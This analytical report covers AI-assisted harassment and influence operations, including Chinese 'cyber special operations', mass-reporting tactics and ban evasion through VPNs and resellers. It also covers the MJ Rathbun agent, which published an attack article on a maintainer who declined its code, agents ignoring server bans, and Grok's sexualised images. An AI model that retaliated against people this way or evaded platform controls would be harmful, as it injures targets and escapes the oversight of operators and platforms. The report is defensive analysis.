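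Operators can also use accounts they created long before a campaign. Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, found more than 50 fake X profiles that urged Iranians to revolt, in an operation probably run by Israel. The operator created the network in 2023 but hardly used it until January 2025, according to Schneier on Security's *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran* (2025).

A **persona** consists of a name, a face and a life story. The operator of the fox8 botnet stole photographs to use as faces. Langmoen reports in *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media* that, according to OpenAI, Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent journalists. In the Zurich experiment, the model seems to have made up a life story whenever one would help an argument.

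**Posting** covers writing the messages and deciding where and when they appear. An operator who uses a commercial model sends every request to the company that runs it, so the company has a chance to notice the operation. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of probably Chinese accounts that were using ChatGPT to write posts against American data centres, an operation it called "Data Center Bandwagon". If the operator runs an open-weight model on their own computers, no company sees the requests.

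Finally, **supervision** means checking the output and replacing what fails. The Zurich team had a person read every comment, and nobody complained of bots. The fox8 operator evidently didn't read every post, and the network published the language model's refusals. Leaving supervision to agents saves labour but should make such mistakes more likely, though a model without safeguards will rarely refuse.

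| Network | What exposed it | Who found it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox8 | Posting: refusals and shared links | Yang and Menczer | Published dataset |
| Zurich accounts | Unknown for 21 accounts; the operators disclosed the scheme | Reddit, then the researchers themselves | Archive of comments |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Posting: requests to ChatGPT | OpenAI | OpenAI's statement |
| IntelEye | Probably account supply | Meta and US intelligence | Statements by officials, Meta and IntelEye |
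| Iranian agents | Not disclosed | US intelligence, technology companies and researchers | Unnamed officials and researchers |
| X's 200,000 accounts | Not disclosed | X | X's statement |

The IntelEye entry is inferred from Meta's description of the case as a coordinated effort to create inauthentic accounts on several platforms. If the inference is right, the platforms caught this network through its supply of working accounts, the one thing its agents could not generate themselves.

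### How far this has gone

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that these networks are developing into malicious AI swarms, which they define as sets of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals in varied voices, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. A swarm could avoid the repetition that gave older bots away, test many versions of a message, and keep the ones that worked.

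Harassment is one of the harms that Schroeder and colleagues project, though they don't cite a case. Thousands of personas could attack a politician, journalist or whistleblower with tailored abuse, adjust it to the target's replies, and still look like a spontaneous public reaction. The target might have left public life by the time a platform worked out that the crowd was artificial.

They don't expect any detector to be conclusive, because attackers can train swarms to imitate a real grassroots campaign. They propose that platforms monitor continuously for coordination, under outside audit, mainly to make attacks more expensive. They also propose optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably came from a swarm and let each user hide them. A shield would give the councillor a receiver-side control, but it would depend on the detector's accuracy. The swarm could also file false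 reports en masse to have her own posts labelled.

Most operators appear not to have got this far. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, an analysis by the American defence contractor Two Six Technologies, counted between 5,000 and 11,000 inauthentic accounts each for China and Russia on X at any time from 2024 to 2026, with no major increase. The accounts' output halved over the period. Operators were reusing old accounts for new campaigns and had not widely adopted agents to create new ones, either because they lacked the skill or because X's defences were good enough to stop them.

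Two Six could count only the accounts it recognised, so its figures would omit any swarm that escaped detection. The figures are also hard to reconcile with X's announcement of 200,000 accounts in a single Chinese bot farm. But Two Six counted active accounts that it linked to state campaigns, and most of the accounts X announced may have been idle or posting ordinary spam. Until X describes those accounts, its figure is weak evidence that agents have changed the scale of these operations.

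The networks of 2026 fit Schroeder and colleagues' definition in two respects: they had little human oversight and worked across several platforms. There is no record of whether they kept consistent characters or adapted to the people they met, but officials called them "crude", which suggests that they did neither very well.

Those shortcomings would hinder an election campaign more than a pile-on, which can overwhelm the councillor however unconvincing the senders are.

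## China's “cyber special operations” against dissidents

A harassment campaign that OpenAI disclosed on 25 February 2026 is better documented than the agent networks because someone involved repeatedly asked ChatGPT to edit the campaign's paperwork.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one ChatGPT account whose user OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly wanted help polishing status reports on "cyber special operations", which combined covert propaganda with the harassment of government critics in China and abroad. OpenAI banned the account and compared the user's claims with public online posts. ChatGPT wrote little of the abuse. Lyngaas reports in *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* that the user treated ChatGPT like a diary, while other tools produced much of the content.

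### The scale the user claimed

The user claimed that 300 operators worked on these operations in one province and that other provinces had equivalent teams. Together, the teams supposedly used thousands of accounts, many of them fake, to publish millions of posts on Chinese networks and tens of thousands on more than 300 foreign platforms. At different times, the user mentioned over 100 tactics, in categories such as manipulating narratives, exploiting platforms, and exerting social and psychological pressure.

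Public posts cannot show how many people a police force employs, so the user is the only source for the staffing figures. People who write status reports also have a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025) describes operators in another Chinese campaign who used ChatGPT to draft their own performance reviews. But this user also recorded failures, and the US Department of Justice had already accused Chinese officers in 2023 of using fake accounts to harass dissidents abroad.

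The Chinese government rejects such accusations. When the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) asked about a phishing campaign against its reporters and their contacts, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called transnational repression (a government's intimidation of critics abroad) "a completely fabricated narrative".

### What OpenAI could match

| Target | What the user said the teams did | What OpenAI found |
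|---|---|---|
| More than 20 dissidents | Published their personal details on a website | A site with the same unusual name |
| Jie Lijian, an activist | Spread a false report of his death | Press coverage and an X account that fit the claim |
| Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li", and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders | Harassed both online | Insulting replies from an X account that later attacked Japan's prime minister |
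| Wang Dan and two other dissidents | Linked all three to a sex scandal with false claims | Posts on several platforms naming the three together |
| Hui Bo, a critic on X | Provoked, reported and impersonated him | A restricted account and many lookalikes, but no direct evidence of the reports |
| A pro-Taiwan account on X | Sent it hostile comments and terrorist images, and filed false reports | No match |
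| An unnamed dissident, apparently in the US | Posed as US immigration officials to threaten the person | No match |

The match for the website is among the strongest because many groups might publish a critic's personal details, but few would choose the same name for the site. The user called it the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", which was also the logo of a site that OpenAI exposed in May 2024. OpenAI linked that site to Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda network that Meta attributes to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

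Public evidence also closely matches the user's description of operators posting a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone in large numbers. Voice of America's Chinese service reported in October 2023 that such material about Jie had spread that August. OpenAI then found an X account calling itself the "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee", which had posted an obituary on 24 August 2023. The date and details agree, but they don't prove who ran the account. This kind of reputational attack is especially cruel because anyone who knows Jie may believe it before a platform removes it.

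The X account that insulted Teacher Li sent nine replies to one of his posts over five days in January 2025, some of which accused him and Safeguard Defenders of spying. It then posted nothing until 19 November, when it published six attacks on Sanae Takaichi, by then Japan's prime minister.

The most frightening claims are the hardest for an outsider to check. According to the user, over 50 fake accounts attacked the pro-Taiwan account, partly through direct messages that only the target and X could see. The user also described an offline operation in which officers put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives, photographed the posters, and circulated the pictures as if someone else had put them up.

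### Mass reporting and the case of Hui Bo

The user's account of the campaign against Hui Bo explains how mass reporting can work even on a platform that checks complaints. Operators posted abusive replies to Hui's posts, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of reports claiming his replies broke X's rules, to get X's automated systems to penalise him.

On 29 November 2025, OpenAI found that X had restricted Hui's account, so that visitors had to click past a warning to see it. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the reports. X may have restricted the account for another reason, and only X has the records to settle this.

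Provocation makes the tactic harder to counter. If operators complain about something Hui never wrote, the platform can reject the complaint and penalise the people who sent it. But if they provoke him into an angry reply, that reply may break the rules. A reviewer who sees only the reply, and not the abuse he was answering, could uphold the complaint and be applying the rule correctly.

Sending thousands of reports helps as well. Suppose that a platform judges every complaint separately, wrongly upholds one baseless complaint in 1,000, and makes these mistakes independently. If attackers file 2,000 baseless complaints, the chance that at least one succeeds is

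1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

If the complaints concern only 20 replies and the platform judges each reply once, the chance falls to about 2%. At the illustrative prices used earlier, 2,000 machine-written complaints would cost $62 if each account filed ten.

A platform can therefore use the number of complaints to decide how soon to review a post, but should not treat it as evidence that the post broke a rule. The platform also needs to show reviewers the whole exchange. Both measures take more of reviewers' time, and a person under attack may have to wait longer for help. A platform could limit the extra work by requiring it only before penalising an established account, which has more to lose.

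According to the user, the teams also forged evidence. Some false reports included AI-generated "screenshots". Operators also once forged US county court documents and presented them to a platform to try to get content removed, but did not follow through. A platform can check a screenshot of one of its own posts against its records, but it has to contact the court to check a court document.

Impersonation made Hui harder to find. The user said the teams had created dozens of accounts that looked like his, and when OpenAI searched X for his name, the top results were copies rather than his verified account, which had 11,055 followers. Some copies displayed an email address and phone number that the real profile did not. On Bluesky, OpenAI found five accounts posing as Hui, all created on 5 December 2024. The user said operators had made such accounts to be on the platform before the dissidents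 were. If Hui had moved to Bluesky to escape the attacks on X, his followers would have had to work out which account was his.

### The campaign ChatGPT refused to plan

In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Takaichi, who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and was about to become prime minister. ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, which included fake accounts that would complain about the cost of living, emails to politicians from invented foreign residents, and accusations that Takaichi had far-right sympathies.

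At the end of the month, the user returned on the same account with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The posts OpenAI found did not appear to come from its models. The operators probably used a different model, according to CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics*. The refusal delayed them by about two weeks, if at all.

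The campaign still failed to attract an audience. A month after it began, none of the YouTube videos that OpenAI checked had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. By the user's count, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. The user had little reason to invent such a loss, so this figure is more believable than most of the others.

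Replacing 200 accounts at the earlier price of $0.30 each would cost $60. In November, OpenAI found accounts posting the same memes with a corrected version of the Japanese hashtag, so the removals had not ended the campaign, though they may have helped keep it small. OpenAI could see only posts that were still online, and some of the missing posts may have drawn more engagement.

Other Chinese operators plan for losses of this kind. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers the "Data Center Bandwagon" operation described earlier. Its operators, probably employees of a private company working for provincial governments, used ChatGPT to edit a report on how to keep Facebook accounts running for a long time, which recommended backup accounts.

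### Shares and views do not measure harm

One of the user's updates covered over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of these posts, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. That is a poor result for propaganda, but shares and comments don't measure whether harassment reached its target. People don't share terrorist images sent to them by direct message, and Teacher Li could read nine insulting replies even if no one else did.

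OpenAI usually rates covert campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. In its June report, OpenAI gave a 1 to the "Tech and Tariffs" operation, whose users also produced comments to harass dissidents. That is a reasonable rating of the operation's influence on the public, but it does not measure the effect on the dissidents.

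The user claimed in reports that some targets had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely. OpenAI could not verify this but wrote that such claims "should not be taken lightly". On 30 November 2025, Teacher Li, Hui Bo and the pro-Taiwan account were all still active. These well-known targets had already endured years of abuse or built up a following, so they may be unusually hard to silence. An investigator would find it much harder to notice someone who stopped posting after a week.

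*Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an unsigned response written from the dissidents' side, describes the report as confirming what they "have experienced for years". ICIJ and its partners gathered firmer evidence in 2025 by interviewing more than 100 people whom Beijing had targeted, about half of whom had faced online smears, hacking attempts or phishing. One of them, the Paris-based artist Jiang Shengda, receives two to four phishing emails a day, and security officials in Beijing have often visited and questioned his family. Emile Dirks, who studies Chinese surveillance, told ICIJ that even a failed attack can have a "chilling effect" because people learn from it that they are being watched.

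Insults from a stranger may be more frightening when the target knows that the stranger's organisation can reach their parents. Counting abusive messages would not measure that difference.

### What a ban at the provider achieves

A model provider, like a platform, usually enforces its rules by banning accounts. It can also make the model refuse particular requests, but in these cases refusals protected dissidents unevenly. When users in the Data Center Bandwagon operation asked ChatGPT for short comments insulting Teacher Li, it refused to produce personal attacks on him. The Tech and Tariffs users, however, obtained large batches of comments, including some intended to harass Chinese dissidents.

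A ban should hinder these users more than a refusal, because they lose the account for every purpose. But OpenAI already prohibited access from China, and both groups got around this with VPNs, which hide where a user is connecting from. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russian and Iranian operators banned in October also used VPNs.

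A banned operation can return. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian campaign, apparently run by a marketing company, that OpenAI and other companies disrupted in 2024. By October 2025, OpenAI had caught it using ChatGPT again to write for websites posing as the same African and British news outlets. The operators now made far fewer images with OpenAI's models and used other companies' tools to produce videos.

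OpenAI could recognise them partly because they were still writing for the same brands. A harasser who used ChatGPT only to draft private messages would leave no such trail. The published reports do not show that the Chinese law enforcement user came back. Other Chinese operators targeted Teacher Li in the June cases, but they seem to have been different people. A shared target is weak evidence of a returning user when a government has chosen the target.

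Resellers make it even harder for a provider to keep someone out. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes commercial services that sell access to its Claude models through networks of fraudulent accounts. "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place", the company writes, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The case concerned Chinese AI companies copying Claude's abilities, and Anthropic does not connect it with harassment. But a harasser who bought access from such a service would still have it after Anthropic banned one of the service's accounts.

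Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its transparency figures. In the same period, users filed 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 succeeded, so the company does ban people by mistake. The ban total covers every kind of violation, and it counts a user with five banned accounts five times.

### Checking who the customer is

An identity check could make a banned account much harder to replace. Anthropic began asking some users for government-issued identification in April 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). Users must present a physical photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks* reports that the checks also involve a selfie and may appear during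 routine reviews or for other safety and compliance reasons.

An identity check is a serious obstacle for a lone harasser. Most people have only one or two identity documents, and using one tells the provider who they are. A police force with 300 operators has 300 sets of genuine documents, and its government can issue more. A Chinese passport also wouldn't show that the user was breaking the location rule, since many Chinese citizens live in countries where Claude is available. If the user buys access from a reseller, the check may identify only the person who opened the reseller's account.

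The checks also burden the people these operations target. Dissidents who use a chatbot to translate testimony or draft complaints have good reason not to link their passports to that work. PYMNTS reports that an outside company, Persona, holds the documents and selfies, although Anthropic can see them when necessary, for example to decide an appeal. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most users, but people who use a VPN to avoid surveillance may look suspicious too.

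### What companies can learn from one another

Neither an AI provider nor a social media platform can see a whole operation alone, because the provider sees the drafts and plans while the platform sees the accounts, devices and complaints. OpenAI's *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025) describes a Chinese network that OpenAI banned after a lead from Meta. The network had used ChatGPT to write posts and to ask how to collect personal data from X and Bluesky.

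In Hui Bo's case, it could also be useful for OpenAI to share information with X. OpenAI has a description of how operators provoked and reported him, and X has the complaints. If X compared the two, it could find the accounts that filed the complaints, lift the restriction if they had caused it, and look for other people the same accounts had reported. That would help a target more than removing another 200 accounts that almost nobody follows. In other cases, a lead might add little. For example, X had already suspended a group of accounts linked to the Tech and Tariffs operation before OpenAI published its findings.

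OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, shows how much a provider can learn even when its model writes little of the content. It describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed articles under the names of invented journalists. The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The internal reports discussed wages, hiring and firing, which led OpenAI to conclude that the group controlled a supposed research centre, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). OpenAI rated the campaign 5 on the Breakout Scale, while few earlier campaigns had scored above 2. Bot Mutiny adds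 that OpenAI passed information about both campaigns to the authorities.

Exposing an operation may not shut it down. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described how an investigation of social media posts led to a supposed institute with a website full of copied research. The site stayed online and kept publishing after the ban, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. A ban also stops the provider from seeing what the operators do next, which is a reason to gather evidence and warn the platforms before closing the accounts. But while the provider waits, the model may keep helping the operation.

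### Models with no provider to ban the user

The Chinese user reported that teams in the province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. All three are open-weight, and the user described running such models locally for monitoring, profiling targets, translation and writing content. OpenAI could not confirm this, but it fits earlier cases. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes users, probably Chinese, who asked ChatGPT to help with social media monitoring software that ran on other companies' models.

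When operators run a model on their own computers, no provider can ban them, check their identity or read their requests. Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the best commercial ones, but that hardly matters for harassment, because operators do not need a frontier model to insult Teacher Li in two sentences or file a complaint about Hui Bo.

The June cases show that some Chinese operators still choose American models, and OpenAI says it cannot tell why. Habit may be part of the reason, or ChatGPT may write more natural English. Neither reason would prevent a careful unit from moving its paperwork to a local model such as Qwen, which could have polished the same status reports without OpenAI seeing them.

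## The MJ Rathbun agent: an attack with no identifiable operator

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun attacked the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, who had just declined its code. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The agent used a single article, whereas the campaign against Hui Bo used dozens of fake accounts. The person who ran the agent later came forward, but only anonymously.

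### How a declined contribution led to an attack

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model use a computer and act online with little supervision. Its account on GitHub, where programmers share and review code, was created on 31 January, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)*. On 10 February it proposed a small change meant to make one matplotlib operation 36% faster.

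Shambaugh closed the request because the project had reserved the task for human beginners. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that he wrote up the task to give new programmers some practice, though doing it himself would have taken less time than describing it. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the change from anyone.

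Within about 40 minutes of the refusal, the agent published "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" on its own website. It had searched Shambaugh's record and found seven of his own speed improvements that the project had accepted, which it presented as evidence of hypocrisy. It also attributed his decision to insecurity, mentioned his hobbies and got some facts wrong. The agent then posted a link to the article under the closed request.

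The agent apologised later that day but kept submitting code to other projects. Longterm Wiki says the article was then removed or renamed, but Shambaugh, writing later, says it stayed up after the apology.

About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its article. He was unusually well prepared. He knew that software had written the article, so he did not have to fear an obsessive stranger, and he had already removed his personal details from data brokers' sites. He spent hours that day writing a reply, which few targets would have had the time or knowledge to do.

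### Whether anyone ordered it

Shambaugh compiled a log of the agent's public GitHub activity, using a method sent by a reader, Robert Lehmann. The log, in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, shows the agent working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The agent published its article about him eight hours in.

The operator came forward about six days after the article appeared and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator said they had neither ordered the article nor read it before publication, and that most of their messages to the agent were five to ten words long. When the agent reported that someone had mentioned it, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". After the article drew complaints, the operator told the agent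 to act more professionally and left it running.

The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality, which OpenClaw reads each time it starts. The file is in plain English and contains none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes the instruction "Don't stand down". Its one main rule is "Don't be an asshole." The agent could edit the file, and the operator says they cannot tell when some of the more combative lines appeared, according to a passage quoted by a commenter on Hacker News.

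Shambaugh weighed three explanations in The Shamblog's post on the operator.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without instructions | 75% | The research and writing were too fast for a person, and the operator denies involvement | Nobody else has seen the operator's messages |
| The operator ordered or approved the article | 20% | The operator could message the agent throughout and waited six days to come forward | The agent apologised and made no other attacks |
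| A person posed as the agent | 5% | By one estimate, people posing as bots produced 54% of activity on Moltbook, the social network for agents | The agent worked day and night for 59 hours |

Some readers thought the operator may have played a larger part. One, Évelyne, found the article too different in tone from the rest of the agent's blog and suspected that a person was role-playing through the agent. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found it plausible that the agent had acted alone, but added that an operator could easily prompt such behaviour while staying in full control. Daniel Feenberg, commenting on *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026), objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt.

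The log is good evidence that a person didn't do all the work by hand. It is much weaker evidence that nobody ordered the attack, because a single short message could have directed it without appearing in the GitHub data. Shambaugh's 75% estimate therefore depends a good deal on the account of an operator who had strong reason to play down their role.

The operator also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company saw all of the agent's activity. OpenAI could reconstruct the Chinese campaign because one user kept returning to the same account. A company that handled only part of MJ Rathbun's work might have seen some code, or a request for a critical article about a named person, which looks much like a request for ordinary opinion writing.

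### What a ban could have done

Before the article appeared, GitHub had little reason to ban the account. It was 11 days old, enough to pass a seven-day minimum age, and had mostly offered code to scientific projects. The attack needed only one account (*n* = 1 in the earlier formula) and one article, so a system such as SynchroTrap would have had no network of accounts to find.

After the attack, GitHub could have done more than most platforms because it hosted both the account and the article, which was on github.io, where GitHub publishes its users' websites. Removing both would have stopped new readers from reaching the article through the link. But much of the harm was already done, as with other reputational attacks, and the agent could have published the article again with another host. Shambaugh also would not have learned from a ban who was responsible.

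Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account, so that a public record would survive. He drew his own log of the 59 hours from that record. He also asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account soon went quiet. His post mentions no penalty from GitHub, and one of the agent's last entries was titled "Before The Lights Go Out", so the operator probably switched it off. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also notes that the agent had by then run for six days after the article.

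### Agents that argue with administrators

A much larger group of agents began to bother strangers that summer. A company called PawLogic launched iLands in late July, according to an iLands press release (2026). Its users create agents that are supposed to earn their own running costs. According to a post by the founder, Kaixin Tang, reproduced by Smith (2026), a new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, each worth about a tenth of a cent of computing, and the average agent spends 230 a day. At that rate, an agent without income would run out in roughly two to six weeks.

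Many agents looked for income by emailing people. Ernie Smith, a freelance writer, says in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) that he received more than a dozen offers of paid research in three days. Jeff Sebo, a New York University philosopher who writes about AI consciousness, told Koebler that he had received about 40 emails in a week, most of them asking for money in some way (*AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, 2026).

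These emails were spam, not abuse, but they reached Sebo much as a pile-on would, with each message harmless alone. If every email came from a different agent, banning one agent would have spared him only one email. Tang apologised to Sebo and said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. iLands added a link that lets people unsubscribe from all its agents at once, and said it was considering limiting how often agents could write and checking for several agents contacting the same person.

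An unsubscribe link of this kind is a control for the recipient, and iLands could offer it because one company ran the whole system. Unlike Shambaugh, Sebo also had someone to complain to. On 23 October the company's website, iLands, counted 77,508 active agents, 5,210 of which had posted, interacted or updated a profile on X.

Agents were also trying to join Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers. On 30 August, Szell (2026) reported that AI bots had driven up attempted registrations on datasci.social by more than 1,000% in a few weeks. The server adopted a humans-only rule, though Szell expected the bots to ignore it.

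On 7 September, jaz (2026), an administrator of the server toot.wales, described an agent that had appealed against its suspension. The agent argued that it had done nothing the server's policy prohibited, and it also emailed the help line. Appeals exist to protect people from mistaken bans, but an agent can write one with almost no effort, and a volunteer has to read it. An operator with many agents could overwhelm a small server with appeals alone.

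Toot.wales then announced that it would charge agents $100 to process an account and $10 per email. On 16 September, jaz posted a message from an agent named Arkady, which had registered before reading the policy. The agent wrote that it could not pay or name a human owner, as the policy required, and asked for its account to be deleted. Another administrator, stux (2026), set similar charges in euros the same day because agents on mstdn.social had been ignoring a ban.

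The connection with iLands is likely but unproven. A moderator of the server wandering.shop, proprietor (2026), linked the registrations on other servers to Smith's article about iLands, but jaz, stux and Szell do not name the service behind the agents they dealt with. The moderator's own server did not have the problem because new members have to ask before joining.

### Making someone answerable

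Shambaugh called for rules that would require AI agents to be identifiable and traceable to their owners, make operators liable, and require platforms to enforce these rules. Each proposal would have changed a different part of his case.

Labelling would require an agent to disclose that it is software, which MJ Rathbun already did. Its website described it as an OpenClaw agent, so Shambaugh knew to apply the rule about human beginners. But he could not tell from the label whom to hold responsible.

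The security expert Bruce Schneier received an email in September that also had no identifiable operator. Its sender introduced itself as an autonomous instance of Claude with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 (Schneier, 2026, *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*). Its rules included not borrowing its operator's identity and not forging documents. An agent can follow those rules and still leave the recipient with no idea who operates it.

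A company that runs a model could label the messages its service sends. But someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the label out, so a legal duty to label would have to fall on that person.

Requiring a responsible operator for every agent would fill the gap. Some communities had adopted versions of this rule by September 2026. Toot.wales requires a named human owner. Matplotlib expects whoever runs an agent to review its code before submitting it. In January, the programming project LLVM adopted a policy that keeps a human involved and bars AI tools from beginners' tasks, according to Longterm Wiki. These rules apply only within each community, and volunteers have to enforce them.

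Such rules apply to the account, whether the model behind it runs at a large company or on a home computer. The obvious way to evade them is to pass the agent off as a person. To prevent that, a platform would have to check its human users too, perhaps with credentials proving they are real people.

Publishing operators' names could also start new harassment. A commenter on Hacker News sympathised with MJ Rathbun's operator for wanting to stay anonymous, given how many angry strangers had read the story. Others replied that the operator was using anonymity to escape responsibility for an agent that had publicly shamed someone. A platform could meet both concerns by disclosing the name only to a court or in response to a serious complaint.

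Operator liability would treat what an agent does as the act of the person who runs it. One commenter in the same discussion said that anyone whose program does something bad has done something bad. This rule is attractive because a court would not need to decide whether MJ Rathbun acted alone. Another commenter objected that an agent can do far more damage than its operator, such as a teenager with three dollars, can pay for. In mid-February, Longterm Wiki noted that no court had decided whether the operator, the maker of the agent software or the model provider would be responsible in such a case.

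Liability would in principle cover people who run models on their own computers, but they would be harder to find. Companies that sell access to models usually hold payment details and connection records, so some of the companies involved could probably have identified MJ Rathbun's operator, even though Shambaugh could not. No provider holds such records for a model that runs on the operator's own computer.

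Duties on hosts could fill part of that gap, because an agent has to publish its attack somewhere, whichever model wrote it. A host could require an operator's contact details before letting an automated account post, act quickly on complaints, and preserve the evidence when it removes something. Preserving the evidence might have mattered most to Shambaugh, who wanted the record kept. An operator could still publish from their own server or use a host in a country without such duties.

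### How few cases are on record

On 14 November 2026, nine months after the attack on Shambaugh, the researcher J. Nathan Matias linked to Shambaugh's story and asked whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used to harass and intimidate people (Matias, 2026). The AI Incident Database lists the Rathbun case as Incident 1373, with six reports, but the database covers AI incidents of every kind.

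The small number of reported cases is poor evidence that such harassment is rare. Targets can report a case only if they know an agent was responsible. MJ Rathbun was open about being software and worked on a site that keeps a public log, but someone intent on harassment would avoid both. Many targets also lack Shambaugh's readership. In a comment under his post on the operator, a reader called Miss Kitty described deleting a social media page after a stalker sent 300 bots, programmed with the reader's personal information, to post insults. The reader added that the police are not equipped to deal with the problem and that websites don't care. The comment gives no evidence and does not name the platform.

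## Grok's sexualised images: stopping abuse at the model

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X, and users can tag it in a reply to ask a question or request a picture. In December 2025, more and more users replied to photographs of real people, mostly women, by asking Grok to put the person in a bikini or remove her clothes. Grok's account then posted the altered picture in the same public thread, so everyone could see which model was producing the abuse.

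xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's website in August 2025, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European nonprofit. The requests on X surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. As Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

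Many requests were plainly meant to humiliate someone. *Grok Unleashed*, a study for AI Forensics (Bouchaud, 2026), describes teenagers who posted pictures of themselves with harmless requests, such as to appear as a ballerina. Under one such post, other users asked Grok to put the girl in an SS uniform, make her ugly and sexualise her, and Grok produced every image. According to Indicator, another user had Grok add a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor.

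### How many images were sexualised

Three groups sampled the images, each with its own definition. Bouchaud collected 20,000 without filtering by subject, classified them with a Google vision model, and confirmed the proportions by checking 100 by hand. For the New York Times, Conger and colleagues ran two models on 525,000 images, one to identify images of women and the other to classify whether they were sexual, and the reporters' team checked a selection. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000.

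| Estimate | Images from | Share | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 53% | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% | Sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 65% | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in underwear or swimwear |

The share reported by The New York Times amounts to 1.8 million sexualised images of women. CCDH extrapolated from its sample to 4.6 million images and estimated that about three million were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. About 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The figure for children is based on only 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

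CCDH did not look at the requests, so its three million pictures may include some of invented people and some that the person shown had asked for. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the 23,000 as a minimum count of child sexual abuse material. CCDH's method does not support that claim, because its definition also covers swimwear. But even the lower estimate is far larger than the 43,000 videos hosted at its 2023 peak by Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material of real people.

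### Why banning the requesters could not have stopped it

The company first responded by threatening users. Musk said on 3 January that people who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences" as if they had uploaded it. X said it removed illegal content, permanently suspended accounts and worked with the police where necessary, according to TechSpot.

The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from 8,500 users, or about 2.4 each. If X had banned every user straight after their first image, including those who had asked for something harmless, Grok would still have posted 8,500 of the images, more than 40% of the total. The true number of requests per user must be higher, because the sample did not include every image, but X could not have reviewed requests nearly fast enough to ban users after one image. According to DW, Reuters counted 102 public requests to put people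 in bikinis in one ten-minute period in early January, or about one every six seconds.

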